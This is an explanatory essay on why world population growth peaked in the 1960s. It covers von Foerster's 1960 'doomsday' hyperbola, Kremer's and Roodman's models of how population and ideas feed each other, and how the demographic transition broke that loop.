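# The Peak in World Population Growth and the End of Hyperbolic Growth

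## What peaked in the 1960s, and what hyperbolic growth means

In the 1960s the world's population grew by a little over 2% a year, faster than ever before or since. In 2026 it is growing by about 0.8%. The growth rate, the yearly increase as a percentage of the population, had been rising for a very long time before that peak. Until 1700 it averaged about 0.04% a year, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), and the population took nearly seven centuries to double from a quarter of a billion in the early 800s to half a billion in the mid-1500s. Later doublings came faster, and the population reached one billion around 1805, two billion in 1927 and four billion in 1974. The next doubling, to eight billion in 2022, took 48 years, one year longer than the one before it, so doubling times had stopped getting shorter.

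### Why sources name different years

Most published dates for the peak fall between 1962 and 1971, and most published values between 2.1% and 2.3%. This spread matters less than it seems, because the peak was a nine-year plateau and a small change in the data can move its highest point. In the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*, a yearly series that begins in 1961, the growth rate is highest in 1963, at 2.12%. It is still 2.05% in 1968 and 2.10% in 1971, and it never falls below 2.04% between 1963 and 1971. Every five-year average within that period is between 2.06% and 2.08%.

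The United Nations publishes a new edition of its population estimates about every two years, and each edition revises past figures as well as projections. Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, puts the peak growth rate at 2.1% in 1962 where it relies on the 2019 edition, and at 2.2% in 1962 and 1963 elsewhere. Its *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) gives 2.3% in 1963 in the text and 2.2% in 1964 in the chart, which uses the 2024 edition.

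China's famine of 1959–61 makes the growth rates of the early 1960s even harder to interpret. The US Census Bureau, in *World Population Growth Rates*, attributes a dip in the world rate in 1959–60 to the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced reorganisation of farming and industry, during which China's death rate rose sharply and its fertility fell by almost half. As the famine ended, deaths fell and births recovered, and the World Bank's figure for world growth rose from 1.36% in 1961 to 2.12% in 1963. Part of the 1963 peak is therefore a rebound from the famine, and estimates with a more severe famine or a faster recovery will also show a sharper peak.

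### Growth rate, yearly additions, population

The number of people added each year peaked much later than the growth rate. It equals the rate multiplied by the population, so it kept rising as long as the population grew faster than the rate fell. Between 1968 and 1990 the rate fell by 15%, while the population rose by half, from 3.5 to 5.3 billion. On the World Bank's figures, the largest yearly increase was about 92 million people, around 1990. The two peaks are easy to confuse. GlobeChart's *Population Growth Trends*, for example, gives an increase of 94 million for 1968, but the counts for 1967 and 1968 in the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* differ by only 72 million. The population now grows by about 69 million a year, with 132 million births and 63 million deaths.

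The population itself has not peaked. The latest UN projections, in *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), show it rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's demographers put the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the 2019 edition projected that the population would still be growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion; the 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

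The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University expect an even earlier and lower peak, of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report on their August 2026 paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). These forecasts of the population's peak are almost thirty years apart, whereas the peak in the growth rate has already been observed.

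### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant. Write N for the population, t for time in years and T for a constant number of years:

dN/dt = N/T

The growth rate then stays at 1/T, so the doubling time is always about 0.69 T. An exponential curve becomes very steep, but it has a finite value at every date.

Growth whose rate itself rises over time is super-exponential. Hyperbolic growth is the kind of super-exponential growth in which the rate rises with size. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to size, so that twice as many people grow twice as fast in percentage terms:

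dN/dt = N²/C

Here C is a constant measured in person-years. Dividing both sides by N² turns the equation into a statement about 1/N, because the rate of change of 1/N is –(1/N²) dN/dt. So 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. It falls in a straight line, and a falling straight line must hit zero at some date. Call that date t_s. Then

1/N = (t_s – t)/C, or N = C/(t_s – t)

N becomes infinite when 1/N reaches zero, so t_s is the singularity date. The singularity is a property of the fitted curve, not an event to expect. The growth rate is dN/dt divided by N, which equals N/C, and substituting the solution for N gives 1/(t_s – t). The population therefore grows at 2% a year 50 years before t_s and at 4% a year 25 years before it.

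Suppose C is 180 billion person-years. A population of 3 billion then grows at 3/180, or 1.7% a year, and is 60 years from the singularity date. When it reaches 6 billion, it grows at 3.3% a year and is 30 years away. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

### The doomsday paper of 1960

Those are roughly the numbers that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, since its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that this need not hold for creatures that can talk to each other. People form coalitions, and a population that communicates well enough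 comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature. More people may then make a stronger player, and the growth rate may rise with numbers. (The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a more specific reason, that more people have more ideas.)

To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They did not assume that the growth rate was exactly proportional to size. They let it vary as a power of N and let the data choose the power, along with the constant and the singularity date. The best fit was

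N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 – t)^0.99

The exponent, 0.990 with an error of 0.009, is so close to 1 that the fitted curve is almost a simple hyperbola. The constant had an error of about 8%, and the population estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. That is a good fit for a formula with three adjustable numbers and two thousand years of patchy data.

The date was partly a joke. A decimal of 0.87 does fall in mid-November, but the 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gives the singularity date an error of five and a half years either way. He also did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported this within weeks, describing the equation as a way to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring. The paper ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold the population steady by reducing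 the average family to just over two children. It lists heavier taxes on larger families as one way to do this.

Several people checked the curve over the following decades. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used the 1972 population of 3.73 billion and his own estimate of the constant to calculate that 54 years remained, which again gave 2026. The replies Stuart Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* include James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

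DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong" and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about low birth rates rather than overpopulation. On November 13, 2026, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but less fair to the paper, which recommended exactly that choice and a family size not far from the UN's current figure of 2.3 births per woman. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, defends it similarly in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), describing it as a tongue-in-cheek argument that humanity should act on population growth before the planet's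 limits did so.

### The curve against the record

The table compares the formula with recorded figures to show how long it worked. The recorded populations up to 2000 are the World Bank's 1968 count carried forward at the Bank's published growth rates, and the 2025 figures are from the UN. All populations are mid-year, and each growth rate covers the previous twelve months.

| Year | Growth rate on the 1960 curve | Recorded growth rate | Population on the 1960 curve | Recorded population |
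|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 1.68% | 2.05% | 3.19 billion | 3.53 billion |
| 1975 | 1.91% | 1.86% | 3.62 billion | 4.06 billion |
| 1990 | 2.69% | 1.74% | 5.10 billion | 5.30 billion |
| 2000 | 3.68% | 1.36% | 7.01 billion | 6.16 billion |
| 2025 | 54% | 0.8% | 131 billion | 8.23 billion |

At its peak, the actual growth rate was higher than the hyperbolic curve's, but in the 1960s it stopped rising. The curve's rate climbs from 1.55% in 1963 to 1.77% in 1971, while the recorded rate stayed at around 2.1%. The curve's rate overtook the recorded rate between 1974 and 1975.

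The population fell below the curve almost twenty years after its growth rate did, because it was already above the curve when the rate dropped. In 1960 it was about 7% above, which is within the scatter of the original fit. The gap widened while the recorded growth rate exceeded the curve's, reaching 12% by 1974. It then shrank, slowly at first and then quickly as the curve steepened, to 4% in 1990 and to zero between mid-1993 and mid-1994. Serrin and Umpleby both wrote while the population was above the curve, so Umpleby's title was correct even though growth had dropped below the hyperbolic rate twelve years earlier.

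Others have dated the crossing to about the same time. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, a difference that a revision of about 1% in the data would explain. The year is uncertain in any case, since moving the constant within its stated error shifts the crossing to anywhere from about 1985 to about 1998. The formula's later failure is clear. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the formula had the population doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

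### A refit, and a forecast for 2030

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole record. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, with T at 2,800 years. Growth then became super-exponential, following an equation that adds the two terms defined above, N/T and N²/C. Around 1700 (the two fitted curves cross in 1693), it switched to a hyperbola about four times as steep, with C at 263 billion person-years and a singularity date of 2030. From about 1800 to 2000, the plot of 1/N is close to a straight line.

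Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air and population rose together from 1700 to 2000. The match is close, but it is weak evidence of which drove the other, or whether something else drove both. The switch matters more here than its cause, because if it is real, the two-thousand-year curve of 1960 looked smooth partly because the early data were sparse.

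After 2000 the values of 1/N bend away from the line and stay above zero. Yakovenko describes the bend by replacing t_s – t in the hyperbola with √((t_s – t)² + τ²), where τ is a cutoff time, fitted at 32 years. Under this formula, the population reaches a maximum of C/τ, or 8.23 billion, in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

This forecast is already failing. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reproduces the UN's 2024 edition, puts the population at 8.232 billion in mid-2025 and 8.301 billion in mid-2026, so it passed the forecast maximum about five years early and is still growing. Yakovenko fitted World Bank data, which run slightly lower than the UN's, but the World Bank's count of 8.06 billion for 2023 also passes 8.23 billion by mid-2026 if growth since then has been between 0.8% and 1% a year. His formula is even further off on the growth rate. It implies about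 0.4% for 2026, less than half of the UN's 0.83%, and the UN does not expect the rate to fall even to 0.5% until 2046.

Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two after 2030 but says this would not alter his main findings. The 2030 date follows from his formula, which is symmetrical about the singularity date, t_s, and so must peak then, whatever that date turns out to be. It is not an independent estimate from recent births and deaths. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier kept the same hyperbola from rising to infinity by capping the yearly additions instead of the population, and his curve levels off and never declines. A hyperbola fitted to past data can show that growth no longer follows it, but future growth depends on how many children people have.

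## The theory that more people meant more ideas, and its evidence

Von Foerster's coalitions loosely explained why a larger population should grow faster. Economists have since developed a more precise explanation, which starts from the fact that ideas are what they call nonrival. Any number of farmers can use the knowledge of how to make a plough at the same time, though two farmers cannot use the same plough at once. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a million, so each discovery does more good in a larger population. A larger population also has more people who might make the discovery, as the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960.

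David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a worked example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). An economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Doubling the workers, machines and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. The second copy needs no new technology, because both can use the same ideas. If technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to four. Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling every input more than doubles output. The economy can now invest four times as much. Each input grew by one unit in the first generation, from one to two, and grows by four in the next, from two to six. Tripling all the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36.

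Growth speeds up in this example because every input is accumulable, meaning that its stock grows when output grows. Machines are accumulable, and people were too, as long as more food meant that more children survived. In Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s, by contrast, the workforce and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output, and the economy settles into steady growth. The ideas feedback loop works only if more people produce more ideas and more output produces more people.

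### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a short derivation. Let A be the level of technology and p the population (N in the earlier equations). Land is fixed, so output is

Y = A p^α

with α between 0 and 1. Each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before, and income per person, A p^(α–1), falls as the population rises.

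Next comes an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income is above some subsistence level, ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. Kremer simplifies by letting population adjust at once, so that income always equals ȳ. Solving for p gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1–α))

Technology therefore sets the size of the population. If land's share of output, 1 – α, is a third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

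Finally, each person is as likely to invent something in a large population as in a small one, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = g p

where g is research productivity per person. Taking logarithms of the population equation and differentiating shows that population grows 1/(1–α) times as fast as technology. Hence

(dp/dt)/p = g p/(1–α)

This is the simple hyperbola, with the constant C equal to (1–α)/g.

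Kremer argues that world population matters more than national population because ideas cross borders, if slowly, which answers the objection that populous countries have not been especially inventive. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it made better use of technology invented elsewhere. Kremer also allows that crowding may make people poorer and so less inventive. But if land's share of output is a third, extra people would slow technological progress only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of their income.

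The assumption about research is harder to defend. It implies that a given number of people always raise technology by the same percentage, however advanced it is. Kremer therefore also considers a version proposed by the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = g p A^φ. The simple model has φ = 1, and a φ below 1 means diminishing returns to research. The population growth rate is then proportional to p raised to the power 1 – (1–α)(1–φ). If α = 2/3 and φ = 0, the power is 2/3, so growth is still hyperbolic.

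The power falls to zero when φ reaches –2, and modern estimates are about that low. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' figures for American research between 1930 and 2015 imply a φ of –2.1, according to Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). This supports an objection in Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's model may not predict hyperbolic growth if its key parameter is estimated from recent data. But in the version of the model that includes machines, with land's share at a tenth, the same φ gives a power of about 0.7. It is also unclear whether figures from modern laboratories apply to Bronze Age farmers.

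### A million years in one regression

Kremer tested his prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, most of them from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). He divided the record into 37 periods and compared each period's growth rate with the population at its start. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The fitted line passes almost through the origin, as the model requires. Its slope corresponds to a C of about 190 billion person-years, close to the 179 billion in the 1960 formula.

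The R² overstates the support for the theory. Almost all the variation in growth rates comes from the last two centuries, and ancient growth rates were so close to zero that any line through the origin passes near them. When Kremer gives longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changes but the R² falls to 0.62.

The line also fits the ancient world badly. Starting from McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, a hyperbola with this slope reaches only about 5 million by 1500, whereas their estimate for 1500 is 425 million. Kremer notes that some estimates for 10,000 BC are as high as 10 million. Even starting from 10 million, reaching the population of 1500 takes a slope of 0.85 percentage points per billion people, more than 1.5 times the slope he found. Small populations evidently grew faster than they would have if the growth rate were strictly proportional to population.

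### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions instead of relying on the shape of a curve. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, and the people in them lost almost all contact with one another. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, those with more land had more people and should have advanced faster.

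By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. If every order were equally likely, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island.

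| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The results for density are less tidy. The range for Tasmania extends both above and below the figure for mainland Australia, and Kremer attributes this overlap to the mainland's deserts. The model's prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated density. To match the Old World at all, Kremer had to make growth respond to population about six times as strongly as in his regression. He shows that the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 if the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BC and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region. That narrows the gap, but he chose both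 assumptions after seeing the result.

The odds of 1 in 24 also don't rule out other causes that would rank the regions the same way. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) proposes one, the supply of wild species suitable for farming. Of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated before modern times, 13 came from Eurasia, one from the Americas and none from Australia. Diamond adds that crops and inventions spread more easily across Eurasia, which runs east to west, than along continents that run north to south. These differences could explain the gap between the Old World and the Americas even if population had no effect on ideas.

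A lack of large animals to domesticate does not explain why Tasmania had simpler technology than mainland Australia, since the mainland had none either. Diamond himself, in a 1993 article that Kremer cites, attributed Tasmania's simple technology to its small population. The comparison between Tasmania and the mainland is therefore the best evidence for Kremer's theory in this test, though it covers only two societies, both foragers.

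### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman repeated the exercise with gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. He regards output as a better guide than population to the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The core of his model is

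growth rate = s y^B

where y is GWP and s is a constant. With B at zero growth is exponential, and with B at 1 it is the simple hyperbola. Roodman adds a constant term for depreciation and a random shock at every instant. A plague or an early invention then changes all later history, as it would in reality. In one of his simulated histories output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it has not done so by AD 5000.

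In the best fit, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. Any B above zero implies a singularity date. Starting from 2019 output, the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. For population alone, B is about half of Kremer's estimate of 1.03, and the median date is 2175.

The model fits the overall trend of the series but not the last two centuries. When Roodman predicted each value using only earlier data, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the errors would be scattered instead of coming in runs. A smooth curve with B at 0.55 and a singularity date of 2047 would have grown by about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, but the world economy grew by 3.7% a year, doubling in that time. Extending the data from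 2000 to 2019 also moved the median singularity date from 2031 to 2047.

Roodman thinks the model's prediction of infinite output shows that it leaves out something that matters at high growth rates, such as natural resources or the time it takes people to adopt inventions. He also concludes from it that the world economy is less stable than models of steady growth imply, and could either accelerate again, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

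### How far to trust the ancient figures

Kremer and Roodman both rely on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for ancient populations, so their results are not independent. The Yale economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined the atlas closely in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) and found that most of its national figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admit that they had no basis for calculating the Maghreb's population before the 19th century, but they give figures for two thousand years. They assigned the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries. They also often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, which makes the figures a poor measure of economic growth. Angus Maddison, whose income estimates Roodman uses, copied many of their population figures. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's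 numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors would hide the pattern instead of creating it. If an estimate is too low, growth in the following period looks too fast, so small populations wrongly seem to grow quickly. He also found slopes between 0.50 and 0.82 using three other compilations of world population. His argument deals well with random errors, but some of the errors may not be random.

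The clearest case is the estimate for AD 1. McEvedy and Jones put the population at 170 million, about 100 million less than in AD 1000, because, in a passage Guinnane quotes, this "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. Their figures have growth speeding up from 0.037% a year in the ten thousand years before AD 1 to 0.061% in the 1,500 years after. The demographer John Durand gave ranges with midpoints of 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. With those midpoints and the same starting population of 4 million, growth instead falls from 0.043% a year before AD 1 to 0.035% after.

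The evidence that growth accelerated over longer spans is much stronger. Growth of 0.037% a year doubles a population about every 1,900 years. At that rate, the population would have doubled a hundred times between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, producing far more than a few million people. Growth must therefore have been slower before farming than after it, and it was clearly faster after 1800 than before 1500. Acceleration is doubtful between the start of farming and 1500, the period in which a smooth hyperbola and a series of steps would differ most.

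### Steps or a smooth curve

Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that growth sped up in steps. Using Kremer's population data only up to 1700, he estimated the power of population to which the growth rate is proportional and got a range of about –0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth. He points out that prominent economic historians such as Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. In Allen's account, trade raised English wages, and expensive labour and cheap coal together made it worth inventing machines. Britain had a tiny share of the world's people, and China, with about thirty times as many, made little technical progress in the same period. Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas were the main source of earlier growth. Much of China's growth between AD 200 and 1800 came from clearing land, wider markets and crops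 brought from elsewhere.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the estimates between AD 1 and 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He still preferred a smooth process with random shocks to a theory of steps, because a theory of steps has more adjustable numbers and so should fit better even if it is wrong, and because growth since 1500 has risen too continuously to look like separate exponentials. He answered the British case by arguing that a region that outgrows the rest of the world has little effect on the world total until it is large, and then the total seems to jump.

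Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries could also produce a messy, gradual rise. If so, growth since 1500 cannot show which theory is right, because both were designed to explain it. This seems right, so the test depends on older data, which are not good enough to settle the question.

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above 0. A curve with B at 0.5 still accelerates and has a singularity date. Garfinkel agreed, and his own range for the years before 1700 extends to 0.5, so it does not rule out acceleration of roughly the kind Roodman found. Roodman also tested how much his result depends on the ancient data. He scaled the figures down and then up, by a factor of 2.7 for the earliest ones and by less for later ones. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median singularity date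 stayed between 2043 and 2050. The finding that B is above 0 is therefore robust to errors of this kind. But if large changes to the ancient figures barely affect B, the estimate must depend mostly on modern growth, so it is weak evidence on whether growth was already accelerating smoothly before 1700.

If growth has come in steps, it could still speed up again. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output as a sum of exponential curves, each with its own doubling time. The faster curves started from lower levels and so took longer to dominate the total. From the pattern of past curves, he projected a new one with a doubling time measured in days. Roodman objects that, taken literally, the model has industrial growth already under way at a tiny scale among our ape-like ancestors, and that it offers no theory of how one mode of growth leads to another. He adds that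 if ever faster modes kept arriving, they would lead to a singularity too. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps in the growth rate could make at least one further jump more likely than not, depending on one's starting assumptions. But two jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and they give almost no guide to when a third would come.

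## Why the loop broke: the demographic transition

The ideas feedback loop works only if more output leads to more people, and the demographic transition broke that link. In the transition, death rates fall first, so the population grows faster. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows again. The transition therefore produced the 1960s peak in population growth, which came when falling birth rates began to outweigh falling death rates worldwide.

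In the 1960s women had more than five children on average, according to Our World in Data. The United Nations puts the average at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. More than half of countries are now below the replacement level of 2.1, which keeps a population constant in the long run. The world's population is still growing mainly because past growth left so many people of childbearing age. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think fertility has probably now fallen below replacement for humanity as a whole, which no war or pandemic had ever caused.

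Western Europe went through the same sequence much earlier. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) reports that life expectancy rose from 33 to 40 years in England between the 1740s and the 1840s, and from 25 to 40 in France. Births also rose at first, mostly because better-off people were more likely to marry. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, then fell quickly. Annual births per thousand English women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the 1900s.

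### How prosperity slows population growth

Kremer's simple model cannot produce a transition, because it holds income at subsistence. In his extended model, Kremer lets population respond to income more slowly, at a rate n(y), where y is income per person. This rate is zero at the subsistence level. It rises with income while people are poor, reaches a maximum at some income y*, and falls as people become richer still. Since income per person is A p^(α–1), its growth rate is

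(dy/dt)/y = g p – (1–α) n(y)

The first term is technological progress, which raises income, and the second is crowding on a fixed amount of land, which lowers it. Income stays constant only if the population grows at g p/(1–α), the rate in the simple hyperbola.

That required rate rises with the population. At first the population can grow that fast, but only if people are slightly better off than before, because higher income makes them multiply faster. Income therefore rises slowly over the centuries. But n(y) has a maximum, while the required rate has no upper limit, so once the population is large enough, even its fastest possible growth cannot keep up with technology. Income then rises past y*, and population growth declines because people are richer, without a famine.

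Kremer's estimated slope gives a rough idea of when this should happen. At 0.52 percentage points per billion people, a population of 4 billion would have to grow by 2.1% a year just to keep income constant. That is about the fastest the world population has ever grown, and it reached 4 billion in 1974. The agreement is less close than it looks, because incomes had been rising for well over a century by then and because the slope was estimated from data that include the peak in growth.

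Kremer also tested whether his regression line broke down in 1970. He used a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the data significantly better than one, and found little evidence of a break. A version that gave every period equal weight did show one, at 1960. The main test had little chance of detecting a break because it gave longer periods more weight and his data ended in 1990, leaving only two ten-year periods after 1970. Population grew by 1.86% a year in the 1970s, close to the 1.94% his line predicted, and by 1.81% in the 1980s, when the line predicted 2.33%. The break is no longer in doubt. For today's population of 8.2 billion, the line predicts growth of 4.3% a year, more than five times the actual rate.

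### Why parents had fewer children

Kremer's model assumes that population growth falls at high incomes, but economists disagree about why. In Charles Jones's 2001 model, very poor parents spend extra income on food and more children. But as wages rise, each hour spent on a child costs more in lost earnings, so parents eventually choose smaller families.

Galor and Weil instead emphasise how fast technology is changing, building on an argument about farming by the economist Theodore Schultz. When methods stay the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and school adds little. Faster change makes parents' experience less useful and the ability to judge new methods more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each of them for longer. Those children then improve technology faster, which raises the return to schooling again.

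Population size starts this process in their model. A larger population produces more ideas, and eventually technology improves fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Faster progress also makes parents richer, so for a while they have more children as well as better-educated ones. Later, the shift towards schooling outweighs the effect of higher incomes, and fertility falls. The model therefore includes the period of rising population growth, which a theory of falling fertility alone would miss.

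The two explanations make different predictions about a country that became rich and whose technology then stopped improving. In Jones's model, parents there would still have few children, but in Galor and Weil's they would return to larger families. No country offers a clean test, so the evidence is indirect. Fertility peaked only four years apart in England and Germany, though Britain was much richer at the time, which suggests that income level was not decisive. In England and Wales, people born in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Schooling therefore more than doubled before fertility had fallen very far.

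Recent data also count against income as the main cause. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the latest fall in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. This is compatible with Galor and Weil's theory, which is about the schooling parents want for their children, not the schooling they had themselves. Fernández-Villaverde's modelling, described in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming*, shows a strong relationship between falling fertility and rising education. But either could cause the other, since parents with fewer children can afford to keep each in school for longer.

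### 1880 or the 1960s

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, dates the break to about 1880, when extra output stopped leading to extra people in the richest countries (*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, 2021). Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, similarly dates the start of the transition to the end of the nineteenth century. Fertility in the rich countries began to fall around 1880, but the world's population growth rate did not peak until the 1960s.

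Most people lived in poorer countries, where death rates fell later and birth rates later still. The world population growth rate therefore kept rising for eighty years after the European turning point. In Kremer's data, it rose from 0.8% a year in the last quarter of the nineteenth century to 2.0% in the 1960s.

The earlier date matters more for the ideas feedback loop. After 1880, ideas from the rich countries still helped more people survive, but increasingly in places where few of them had any chance to do research. The loop was therefore already weak when world population grew fastest, which makes the hyperbola's good fit between 1880 and 1960 weaker evidence for the loop than it appears.

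### Why incomes kept growing

Income per person in the countries with the most advanced technology has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, partly because less of the growth in output went into supporting a larger population. In western Europe, according to Galor and Weil, population growth absorbed two-thirds of output growth between 1500 and 1820, 40% between 1820 and 1870, and 20% between 1929 and 1990. The rest went into higher incomes.

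This does not explain why technology kept improving at a fairly steady rate. If φ were 1, as in Kremer's simple model, technology would improve twice as fast with 8 billion people as with 4 billion, and nothing like that has happened. Jones's version with diminishing returns to research (φ below 1) fits better. Kremer writes its general form as

dA/dt = g p^ψ A^φ

where ψ measures how research output rises with the number of people. It is above 1 if researchers make one another more productive and below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of g p^ψ/A^(1–φ). This is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. With the population growing at a rate n, and writing g_A for the growth rate of technology, that means ψn = (1–φ)g_A, or

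g_A = ψn/(1–φ)

The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that long-run growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of researchers, which makes up for diminishing returns to research. Faster population growth therefore leads to faster income growth, while a larger population leads only to a higher level of technology.

Kremer's example sets ψ at 6/5, φ at 2/5 and n at 1%. Technology then grows by 1.2/0.6, or 2% a year. Income per person grows by about 1.7%, because crowding on fixed land slows it by a third of a point. Kremer took the 2% as given, added the condition that population growth be proportional to population in Malthusian times, and solved for ψ and φ. The example therefore shows that one pair of values can produce both hyperbolic growth before the transition and steady growth after it, but it does not test the theory.

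In more recent estimates, population growth accounts for much less of modern growth. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) uses figures from Bloom and colleagues in which 1 – φ is about 3 when ψ is 1, so population growth of 1% a year raises income per person by only about a third of a percent a year. This agrees with another calculation by Jones, summarised in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, in which temporary changes account for about 1.7 points of the 2% annual growth in American incomes since the 1950s. These changes include longer schooling, more people in work and a rising share of workers doing research. None of them can continue indefinitely, since the share of workers doing research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. On this account, growth stayed near 2% after the loop broke because one-off improvements happened to last for several generations.

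### If the population stops growing or shrinks

When n is zero, the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero. But a constant population keeps producing ideas, so technology keeps improving and living standards keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly. With Jones's values, if technology grew by 1% a year at the start, its growth would fall to 0.25% a year after a century. Income per person would by then be about 60% higher.

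If the population shrinks, there is a ceiling. Jones supposes that it falls at a constant rate η forever. With ψ at 1, β standing for 1 – φ and technology initially growing at a rate g₀, its final level relative to today's is

(1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

With g₀ and η both at 1% and β at 3, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. A slightly different pair of estimates gives 1.9, so income per person ends up 60–90% above today's. Jones calls this outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population gradually disappears.

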